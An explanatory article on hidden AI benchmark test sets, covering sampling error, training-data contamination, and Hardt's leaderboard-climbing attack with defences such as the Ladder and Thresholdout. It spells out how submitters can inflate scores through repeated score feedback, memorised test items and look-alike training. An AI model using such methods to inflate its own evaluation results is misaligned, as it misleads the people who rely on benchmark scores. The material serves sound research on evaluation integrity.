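# Private test sets, hidden leaderboards and how long a secret AI evaluation lasts

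## What a hidden test set is and how it can lose its value

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores help people decide which model to buy or deploy. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and correct answers. A hidden test set is one whose holder keeps the questions, the answers or both from the people who submit systems for scoring, so that nobody can prepare a system for the exact items that will decide its score. A holdout set is a part of a test that the holder keeps from someone who has access to the rest.

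Secrecy of this kind tends to wear away, and how fast depends a good deal on how the holder runs the test.

### Why a score on unseen questions estimates ability

Machine learning developers traditionally split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, which they use only to measure how often the finished system is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. The share the system answers correctly estimates its success rate on the whole pool, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates an election result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state that the system must be independent of the test questions for this to work. This means that nothing about those particular questions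 may have influenced how its makers built it.

Even then the estimate carries sampling error. Suppose the system answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability p. Each answer counts as 1 or 0 and has variance p(1−p), so the average over n independent questions has variance p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

About 95% of the time, the observed score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Since nobody knows p, testers put the observed score in its place. In percentage points:

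| Questions (n) | Standard error at p = 50% | 95% margin | Standard error at p = 90% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 | 4.2 | ±8.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 3.0 | ±5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |

Using a hundred times as many questions cuts the standard error by a factor of ten. The error is larger when comparing two systems. If both score near 50% on separate draws of 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and comparing them item by item, which shrinks the error whenever both systems tend to get the same questions wrong.

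The formula understates the error on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets 50 out of 50, p(1−p) = 0, so the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. One alternative they suggest is the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem and gives a range of about 93% to 100% for the same score. This matters particularly for hidden tests, because expert-written questions are expensive and specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of them.

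A hidden test can also be much less precise than its size suggests if its questions are variations on a few ideas. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems generated from templates, each template being one problem with interchangeable details. The standard deviation of the score from one draw of problems to another was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary error formula gave about 3.4 points in both cases.

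### Why a published test tends to stop measuring

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it scraped from the web, where published tests also appear. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: a scraper collects the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions; a developer fine-tunes on question-and-answer sets that contain similar items; or someone deliberately adds the test to the training data. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact matches will miss some contamination. Contamination removes the independence that Dwork and colleagues require, and the score may then measure memory.

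The effect can be large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four public base models, which have had only the first, text-predicting stage of training. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced other questions from the same tests, with reference answers, that were not in the prompt. Over many runs it wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%. When the experimenters marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. That adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but the reproduced text is still strong evidence that it had memorised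 them.

Contamination does not always raise scores much. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French-English models, describes how the developers deliberately mixed test questions into the last stage of training and found that scores rose less than they had expected. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that overlap with a test affects models differently and that inflated scores do not necessarily change the ranking. There is also a historical argument for openness. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that researchers put test sets on the internet, against the statistical rule that they should be locked away. The rankings from the image-recognition benchmarks of the 2010s still held up well on other data, although the absolute scores did not. But developers of that period trained on known data. When models are trained on the web, an outsider usually cannot tell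 how much of the test was in a model's training data, so neither the score nor the ranking is reliable.

### Three ways to run a hidden test

A query here is one scored submission, which gives an entrant information from the hidden test. Who learns what from a query depends on how the evaluation is set up.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the correct answers | What comes back to the entrant |
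|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants upload predictions | The holder and every entrant | The holder | A score |
| Entrants upload a program that runs beside the data | The holder; the program, but not its makers | The holder | A score, perhaps with error messages |
| The tester sends the questions to a model over the internet | The holder and the company that runs the model | The holder | Whatever the tester publishes or passes on, usually a score |

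Uploading predictions is the simplest method to organise. Entrants download the questions without the answers, run their systems on their own computers and send in a file of predictions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes this method on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, where entrants repeatedly check their progress against a holdout set and a separate part of the answers decides the final ranking. Because entrants have the questions, they can study them or even answer them by hand.

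Uploading a program closes that gap, provided the program cannot send the questions out. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, describes this process in its *Official Testing Policy*. Outside developers submit a notebook, a document of runnable code. ARC Prize's staff check the code for anything that logs sensitive information or contacts unknown services, replace the public questions with their own, and run it. But most competitive entries run on computing power rented from another company, which ARC Prize allows, so the questions go to that company even though the entrant never sees them.

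Most commercial models run only on their owners' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses for this purpose semi-private, and it requires zero data retention, a provider's contractual promise not to store what it receives. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a hidden test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, uses no-training or zero-retention terms where a provider offers them, but some providers offer neither and receive the sentences under standard terms. The testers never send out the correct labels, so a company that wanted them would have to pay linguists to work them out again.

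### Five ways a hidden test loses value

If a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and its holder scores unlimited submissions, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can work out every answer. She submits 100 yeses and notes the score, then changes the first answer to no and sees from the new score which answer is right. Repeating this for each question gives her the whole key after 101 submissions, and with it a perfect score, though she would still get only about 50 on 100 fresh questions. This is loss through score feedback, and honest competitors cause a milder version of it without meaning to. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google, explains that as soon as a team modifies its model because of an earlier score, the model depends on the hidden data and the classic guarantee no longer holds. The resulting gain in score, which vanishes on fresh questions,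 is called adaptive overfitting.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that, in the worst case, k scores returned on a test of n yes-or-no questions can inflate a result by an amount of order √(k/n). With 10,000 questions and 100 scores, that is roughly ten points before constant factors, compared with a sampling error of half a point. More answer options make this inflation harder to achieve, and Feldman and colleagues saw little concrete evidence of serious overfitting on the popular benchmarks of the time. Test owners can reduce the risk by allowing fewer queries or returning coarser scores. Dwork and colleagues designed a more elaborate way to limit what is returned, called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout set. If the two agree, the analyst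 learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.

None of that helps against exposure, which happens when hidden questions or answers reach people or servers outside the holder's control. Suppose the holder returns no scores and sends the 100 questions to a company's model just once. The company's server stores them, and months later the company hires people to write good answers to stored prompts and trains its next model on the prompts and answers. Exposure doesn't itself damage the score, but it makes contamination possible, and the holder may never find out whether contamination happened. Promises to limit data retention reduce the risk, as does running the model on a machine the holder controls, but the surest remedy is to replace the questions. Burkert and colleagues do not rotate theirs and acknowledge that the exposure accumulates.

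Look-alike training means training on many tasks that resemble the hidden ones, without having seen the hidden ones. Suppose a test has 100 secret puzzles, and ten published samples show entrants the format. A developer writes a program that generates 100,000 puzzles in the same style and trains a model on them, and the model's score rises from 30% to 80%. It would also score 80% on fresh puzzles from the same holder, so the score is sound by the statistical standard above. That is enough if the holder cares only about such puzzles. But if the puzzles were meant to sample how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, the test has lost most of its meaning, and the holder has to change the type of task because new puzzles of the old type will not restore it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* suggests another remedy: fine-tune every model on the same practice material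 before the test, so that none has "crammed better" than the rest.

Look-alike training is often hard to tell from contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tries two approaches. The first is to alter familiar tasks slightly. After changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Look-alike training or contamination could cause such a drop, but so could changes that made the tasks harder. The second approach is to look for details that practice on similar tasks would not supply. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the same model gave four vocal ranges that the task had never mentioned but the hidden grading program checked. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this match alone proves little. The count across 63 tasks is stronger evidence. An automatic judge flagged unexplained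 grading rules in 9 of them for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

Privileged access means that some entrants can do things others can't, and it can exist even when the test stays secret from everyone else. Suppose one company pays for the 100 questions and receives a copy. Even without training on them, it can focus on the topics that come up. A less visible form of privileged access is being allowed to try many versions in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private variants on Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before a release. If 27 variants each had a true success rate of 50% and erred independently, their best score on a 100-question test would average about 60. Replacing the questions doesn't solve the problem if the funder also receives the new ones. Disclosure, equal rules for all entrants and a holdout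 set that the funder cannot read do help. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that companies that run private evaluations have financial incentives and conflicts of interest that can bias results even when they act in good faith.

Finally, a test can become useless even if its questions and answers stay secret, because the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This is called saturation. If one system gets 97 of 100 questions right and another gets 98, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the one-point lead is too small to show which system is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that private test sets did little to prevent saturation, while a benchmark's age and size strongly predicted it. The study adds that saturation may be good news, since on a valid test it means that systems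 have solved the task. Ranking those systems would still require harder questions.

### What secrecy costs

Only the holder of a hidden test can repeat the measurement or inspect the questions. If five of the 100 answers in the holder's key are wrong, a flawless system scores 95, and readers attribute the missing five points to the system. Users can find and report such mistakes in a public test, but in a hidden one they depend on the holder to look for them. The same is true of questions that are ambiguous or test something other than what the test is named for.

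Holders can reduce this problem by publishing everything except the questions. Burkert and colleagues release their prompts and procedures, along with ten to twenty unused grammar sentences per language, so that another team could build a comparable test. They concede that no one else can rerun the actual items to check a score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a position paper, argues for publishing test data in a form that models can be tested on but cannot learn from. For now, most holders who worry about contamination still choose between an open test that models may have seen in training and a closed one that outsiders must take on trust.

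## The Heritage Health Prize: climbing a leaderboard without reading the data

The Heritage Provider Network, a physicians' group in California, paid for the Heritage Health Prize, one of Kaggle's best-known contests. Entrants received past patient records and had to predict who would go to hospital the following year, and for how long. While the contest was open, the news site Quartz counted 1,431 teams competing for $3 million. The contest ran from April 2011 to April 2013, according to insideBIGDATA's *Health Datapalooza Forum* (2014), and the network gave the winning team $500,000.

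Kaggle scored every submission on 30% of the hidden answers and showed the resulting ranking, the public leaderboard, throughout the contest. The other 70% produced the private leaderboard, which appeared only after the contest closed and determined who won the prize money.

In 2015 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt estimated that an entrant could have climbed from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard with about 700 submissions, using only the scores Kaggle sent back and never looking at a patient record. One real team had made 671 submissions, so that number was roughly achievable. Hardt ran the method on simulated answers because the contest had been over for two years and he did not have the real ones.

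### Turning coin tosses into a score of 56%

The method is easiest to follow with yes-or-no answers. Suppose the public leaderboard uses 10,000 questions and the correct answer is yes for half of them. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject scores about 50%, whether she guesses at random or says yes every time. She then does the following:

1. She tosses a coin for each question and submits the resulting list of answers. She does this 400 times, with new tosses each time.
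2. She keeps every list that scored above 50%.
3. She flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
4. For each question, she takes the answer that most of the 400 lists now give, and submits that.

Her final list scores about 56% on these 10,000 questions. On fresh questions it scores 50%.

The explanation for the 56% starts with a single random list. Its score has a standard error of √(0.25/10,000), or half a percentage point. Scores scatter around 50% in a bell curve, and their average distance from 50% is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 0.4 percentage points. Flipping moves every list that scored below 50% to the same distance above it, so the average list is now right 50.4% of the time.

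Next, consider the vote on one question. Out of 400 votes, she can expect 400 × 0.504 = 201.6 to be correct, and she needs more than 200. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is √400/2 = 10, so the expected number is 0.16 standard deviations above the break-even point. A normal curve puts the chance of a correct majority at 56.3%. The same holds for each of the 10,000 questions, so that is also her expected score. For k lists and n questions, with k well below n, the calculation simplifies to

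score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

so four times as many submissions double the gain.

Changing one answer at a time would eventually recover the whole key, but it starts more slowly. After 400 submissions the entrant would know 399 answers, half of which she already had right, and would score 52%. Flipping the below-chance lists is optional. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version that discards them instead, which would reach about 54.5% in this example.

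Rounding the scores does little to stop her. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works on a test of n questions if each returned score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 questions. Kaggle typically rounded to five decimal places, which is precise enough for the attack to work on any test with up to ten billion answers.

### From yes-or-no answers to hospital stays

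The Heritage contest required numeric predictions, so Hardt needed a more general version of the method. The entrant starts with two different predictions for each patient. For each submission, she tosses a coin for every patient to decide which of the two to use. She keeps the submissions that score better than the average of her two starting entries, then gives each patient the prediction that most of them used. In Hardt's simulation, this reduced the error score from 0.462 to 0.452, which moved the entry up 140 places because so many teams had similar scores.

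Hardt's notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, contains the code and shows how much he had to assume. The test covered 70,943 patients. Hardt invented answers for the public 30%, giving most patients no hospital stay and spreading the rest evenly on a logarithmic scale. He then made the two starting entries by adding random noise to those answers, which a real entrant could not do. The climb itself requires no data, but she would first need two reasonably good predictions from somewhere else, perhaps two of her own earlier models, and they would have to differ enough for a mixture to beat both.

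Hardt's notebook also contains a mistake. He fitted his invented answers to two figures from Kaggle: 0.209, the best single number to predict for everyone, and 0.522, the score for predicting zero for everyone. The score is the square root of an average of squares, but he used 0.522 as the average without squaring it first. The squared value correctly gives a third Kaggle figure that he left out of the fit, the score of 0.486 for predicting 0.209 for everyone. With that correction, about 18% of the simulated patients would have had a hospital stay, compared with about 9% in his version. The attack works either way, but the exact ranks are only illustrative. Reaching first place took many more submissions, and the notebook tries it with five successive runs of 500.

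### Choosing in advance and choosing after each score

Making many submissions does not in itself cause the trouble. Suppose the entrant writes all k lists before she sees any score. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score differs from that list's true success rate by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. If she wants to be 95% sure that none is, she sets 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to 0.05 and gets

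ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

The error therefore grows very slowly with k, as the square root of (log k)/n. The table compares this error with the gain from the majority vote, in percentage points, for 10,000 questions.

| Submissions (k) | Lists written in advance: error limit for all k scores | Final list built from the scores: expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
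| 1,600 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

The gap comes from the number of lists she might end up with. From each score she learns at least whether that list was above or below 50%. Four hundred such results can lead to 2⁴⁰⁰ different final lists, and the calculation has to allow for all of them because nobody knows beforehand which one she will submit. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the limit now grows with √(k/n). For 400 submissions the limit is about 12 points, and the majority vote gets a little over half of that.

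The attack fails on the private leaderboard because the entrant has received no scores from it. Whatever she learned about the public answers, her votes on the private ones are still random. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of them public. The attacker did not need to know which ones were public. The attack produced a strongly misleading public score, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. All the entries in a contest are written before anyone sees a private score, so the slow √((log k)/n) rate applies to the private leaderboard. Luck may still raise the winner's private score, but not by much on a large test. This protection ends once the organiser publishes the private scores and people start using them to build new entries.

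A private leaderboard also doesn't make the public leaderboard more accurate, and entrants use the public one to decide what to try next.

### The Ladder

If the number of possible final lists is the problem, an organiser can reduce it by giving away less. Blum and Hardt designed a scoring rule for this, the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

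1. Compute its score on the public answers, without showing it.
2. If the score beats the entrant's displayed best by more than the margin, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Suppose the coin-tossing entrant's first list scores 50.2% and the leaderboard shows 50. To change the score shown, she needs a list above 51%, which is two standard errors better than chance. About nine of her other 399 lists will score that high, but she learns about only the first, because the leaderboard then shows 51 and she needs more than 52% to change it again. Roughly one random list in 30,000 does that well. She has found one lucky list, but she can't sort the 400 into good and bad.

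The guarantee concerns what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point in the contest between the displayed score and the true success rate of the best submission so far. With a margin η, the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, or 100 times if the margin is one point. To describe everything the entrant has learned, it is enough to say at which submissions the display changed and what it changed to. That takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits, where the ordinary leaderboard may give away k bits or more. The sampling error is then of order √( log(k/η) / (ηn) ), and the margin itself adds up to η. A wide margin shrinks the first part and increases the second. The best compromise gives

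leaderboard error of order ( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

whatever the entrant does. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can do better than order √((log k)/n), even if entrants write all their submissions in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee depends very little on the number of submissions, but it is weak on tests of ordinary size. For 10,000 questions, 95% confidence and the best choice of margin, working through the proof gives an error limit of roughly 16 points after 400 submissions and 19 points after a million. The majority vote attack inflates scores on an ordinary leaderboard by only 6 points after 400 submissions. The proof is therefore useful to an organiser only when entrants can make thousands of submissions or the test is much larger. In the paper's simulation, the Ladder did far better than its worst case, and the displayed score stayed within the range that luck alone would explain,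 even against an attack adapted to be more effective.

The margin is hard to choose, since a good value early in a contest may be too coarse later. Blum and Hardt's second version sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the best so far, question by question, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If the two submissions give nearly the same answers, a small improvement is enough. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because its usual justification assumes that the submissions do not depend on the hidden answers.

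They tried the automatic version on 1,785 real submissions to another Kaggle contest, to predict photo quality. The rankings barely changed. In the private top ten, the entries in 6th and 8th place swapped, and in the public top ten, the entries in 5th, 6th and 7th place changed order. Neither change was statistically significant. But the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that contest, so the trial is evidence that the Ladder does not harm honest entrants' rankings. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

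Entrants get the same reply whether their new model is half a point better or ten points worse, so they can't tell which idea to drop. Blum and Hardt leave open whether this would push people towards better submissions.

An entrant with several accounts can also get around the rule, because each account has its own displayed best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error the same. If the number of hidden answers is fixed, using eight accounts instead of one doubles the error. Contests usually forbid extra accounts, but a Baidu team used them in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that attaches one Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard, regardless of who submitted what.

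Hardt later improved the guarantee by adding randomness. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), the error falls with n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). For 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, that is 2.5 percentage points instead of 4.6. The paper also describes a new attack that distinguishes the randomised version from the earlier ones. It explains that further progress is hard because a better guarantee would also solve part of a more general problem on which researchers have been stuck for years.

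### The reusable holdout

That more general problem is how to answer any question about hidden data accurately when the person asking chooses each question after seeing the last answer. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, does this for an analyst who can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, the algorithm compares the training result with the holdout result. If they differ by more than a threshold, say one percentage point with a little random noise added, it returns a noisy version of the holdout result. Otherwise it returns the training result, which the analyst could have computed herself. Each disagreement uses one unit of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

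The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that any given answer would be almost as likely if any single example in the holdout set were replaced. An analyst who can't detect individual examples can't fit her model to them. Only the number of times she may overfit is limited, and Hardt explains that this limit grows roughly as the square of the number of examples. Questions on which the two results agree don't count towards it, so the total number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout set.

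Dwork and colleagues illustrated the danger with an experiment on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on fresh data. Their imaginary analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation each time. Even with this double check, a useless attribute passes about 5% of the time, which leaves around 500. A classifier that combined 500 attributes chosen this way scored over 63% on the same holdout set and about 50% on fresh data.

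The 63% builds up the same way as the coin-tosser's 56%. Each surviving attribute correlates slightly with the holdout labels by chance, by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and 500 of these small advantages add up to a large one. The analyst was not attempting an attack, but she used the holdout set to choose her attributes and then again to grade herself.

When she used Thresholdout instead, the false gain disappeared. Thresholdout still let her find a good classifier in a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did weakly predict the label.

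These experiments used a threshold of four points and noise of about one point, which is looser than the proof requires. The proven guarantee requires about 1.7 million holdout examples for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use. Thresholdout is also hard to apply to today's benchmarks because it needs training data drawn from the same source as the hidden test. A Kaggle contest provides such data, but a company that trained its model on the web has no training data comparable to a hidden test.

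### How many questions any efficient method can answer

Better algorithms can help only up to a limit. A statistical query is a request for the share of a population that has some property, and scoring a submission is one example. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method with n examples can keep giving accurate answers to more than about n³ such queries if each may depend on earlier answers. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order n². An efficient method that handles nearly n² queries already existed, so the limit can't be lowered much further. If the queries are fixed in advance, plain averages on the same data stay accurate for a number of queries that is almost exponential in n.

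The proof describes an opponent who works out which examples the method holds. Hardt and Ullman use a fingerprinting code, a tool from the film industry's fight against piracy. A distributor marks each customer's copy differently, so that a pirated copy can be traced even if several customers have blended theirs. In the proof, the examples correspond to the customers and the method's answers correspond to the pirated copy. About n² well-chosen queries expose one example. The opponent then leaves that example out of her queries and repeats the process until she has identified all but a few. The method then has almost no data that she hasn't identified, so she can easily ask something that it will get badly wrong. Encryption hides the parts of each query that would otherwise help the method to answer. Steinke and Ullman reduce the number of queries by a factor of n by using a code that keeps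 tracing one example after another, so the opponent doesn't have to start from scratch each time.

The result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all of cryptography makes the same assumption. The result also requires that the examples have somewhat more attributes than the logarithm of n, and that the opponent know the population from which the examples came. Steinke and Ullman show that if there are far more attributes than examples, on the order of n², the limit holds even for a method with unlimited computing power.

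In practice, these results are fairly reassuring for leaderboards. Ignoring constants, a hidden test of 10,000 questions could in principle support up to 100 million adaptive queries, far more than any contest receives, although ordinary scoring can fail completely after 10,001. The Ladder also avoids the limit because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission.

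### Do real entrants behave like attackers?

All of these worst cases involve someone who is trying to exploit the scores, or at least uses them very unwisely. Kaggle entrants have little reason to do this on purpose, since the public ranking wins no money, but they may do part of it by accident. They often train dozens of models, keep the ones with the best public scores and average their predictions, which is close to steps 2 and 4 of the coin-tossing attack. But even with 50 completely random lists on 10,000 questions, keeping the above-chance half and taking a vote would add only about 1.6 points.

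Real models are also far from random. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* finds that models built for ImageNet agree in their predictions much more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that such similarity reduces overfitting. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions, and the gap between their scores would have a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. If they agree on 95%, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. Chance differences between their scores are then smaller, so picking the model with the higher score causes less overfitting.

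The √(k/n) rate applies to yes-or-no questions. For questions with m possible answers, Feldman and colleagues show that the worst case is on the order of √(k·log(n)/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, up to further logarithmic factors. With 400 submissions on 10,000 questions, that is about 4 points if each question has 1,000 possible answers, compared with 20 for yes-or-no questions, ignoring constants. Someone guessing at random among 1,000 labels is nearly always wrong and learns little from each wrong guess about which label is right.

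Blum and Hardt offer an explanation based on habit. Entrants who check the leaderboard only to see whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best, and ignore small changes, are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. This seems plausible for a researcher who wants a clear improvement to publish. It is less convincing for a contest's last week, when teams compete over the third decimal place. The habit also gives no protection when entrants are rewarded for the displayed score itself, as when a company wants to announce a record on a benchmark with no private leaderboard and so gains from every lucky fluctuation.

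In his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt lists overfitting to test sets among the standard complaints about benchmarks, but he argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Similar models, many answer options and sensible habits help to explain how benchmarks could have worked despite the worst-case theory, but an organiser cannot use them to predict how much overfitting to expect in a particular contest. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of overfitting.

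## More than a hundred Kaggle contests: how much did entrants overfit?

Kaggle scores every submission twice, so researchers can measure how much real entrants overfit. It randomly splits the test questions into a public part and a private part, then releases them all together without the answers, so entrants can't tell which part a question belongs to. Entrants submit predictions for every question. The server scores both parts immediately but shows only the public score until the contest closes.

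Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes a contest on telling genuine texts from fake ones. The organisers put 45% of the test texts in the public part and 55% in the private part. They allowed three submissions a day, to discourage overfitting to the public part, and let each team enter up to two submissions in the final ranking. A team has to choose these before it sees any private score. If it doesn't choose, Kaggle takes the submissions with the best public scores.

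The rule for choosing final entries can inflate private scores. In *Will there be a hidden private test set*, a forum thread on the rival platform DrivenData, an entrant learned that the platform would automatically count each team's best submission. He objected that if this meant the best private score, it would reward people for submitting near copies of the same model. His objection was reasonable, because if chance moves the private scores of such copies by about 0.3 points, the best of 100 copies will score about 0.75 points above their average, although none of them is really better.

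Some Kaggle contests don't follow the usual format. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter in a handbook for entrants, explains that organisers of forecasting contests split the test set by date. In some other contests, Kaggle releases only a few sample questions and swaps in the real test set when an entrant submits a program.

### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Kaggle publishes its records of contests and submissions as a dataset called Meta Kaggle. Roelofs and colleagues used it in 2019, when the platform had hosted 1,461 contests. They selected classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and one of five common scoring measures, which left 120. Of these, 34 used accuracy, the share of correct answers; 40 used AUC, which measures how well a system ranks the yes cases above the no cases; and 46 used measures for ranked recommendations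 or predicted probabilities.

Entrants get no feedback from the private part during a contest, so subtracting the private score from the public one estimates adaptive overfitting. Entrants did have the private questions without their labels, and the estimate assumes they did not fit their models to those questions. Roelofs and colleagues thought any such effect was probably small compared with overfitting to the public part.

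They looked most closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions:

| Contest | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top 10% of submissions by public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Public and private scores nearly equal |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Private scores about 1 point lower |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private scores about 1 point higher |
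| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private scores nearly equal |

The paper's appendix gives a much smaller size for the voting contest, 696 examples in each part. The larger figure fits the published graph better, because the graph shows hardly any scatter and its error bars are too short to see, while a score on 696 examples can have a standard error of nearly two points.

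In all four contests, submissions that did better on the public part generally did better on the private part too. If entrants had mainly been overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. The clearest sign of a problem is the one-point gap between the two parts in the Allstate contest. Luck in the split is unlikely to explain it, because the standard error of the gap is about 0.24 points at accuracies around 55%. But the gap is far smaller than the roughly 20 points someone could have gained on the same number of yes-or-no questions by using the coin-tossing attack with 24,532 submissions.

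Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the gaps they saw. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated the probability that a new random split of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, this probability should be below 5% for about 5% of submissions. Most of the four contests had more such submissions than that. The excess was largest among the top 10% by public score and smallest among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, because teams had received no feedback before their first submission.

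The test has weaknesses. It counts gaps in either direction, including those where the private score was higher. It also treats each submission as having its own random split, although all entrants in a contest share one split and many use the same software libraries. If a popular type of model happens to do better on the public questions, hundreds of submissions show the same gap. On very large test sets, even a tiny gap counts as significant.

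### The contests with large gaps

For all 34 accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues calculated the average of public score minus private score over every submission. Most averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread evenly around zero. Five contests had larger positive gaps:

| Contest | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Organisers did not split the sensor recordings at random |
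| DecMeg2014 brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | All data came from seven people, whom organisers divided between the two parts |
| PadhAI text detection | 90 | 210 | Small test set |
| KaKR machine learning month | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Review sentiment (light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |

Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove the luck in a small test set, because all of them are scored on the same questions. If the 90 public questions in the PadhAI contest happened to be easy, they were easy for everyone. In these five contests, the gap was also smaller among the best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have been greatest. Roelofs and colleagues therefore did not count the contests as examples of such overfitting.

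Nearly all the large gaps occurred in contests set up for courses. Any Kaggle user can create one, for instance as a university project in which students compete for grades, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that these contests received less quality control than contests with prize money.

Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. All five outliers had fewer than 5,000, and the larger contests showed no gaps of that size. But this is weak support for the number, since they had attributed those gaps to noise and bad splits rather than to adaptive overfitting. The contests are more direct evidence that small tests give unreliable scores, and they leave open how many submissions a 500-question test can allow before entrants overfit to it.

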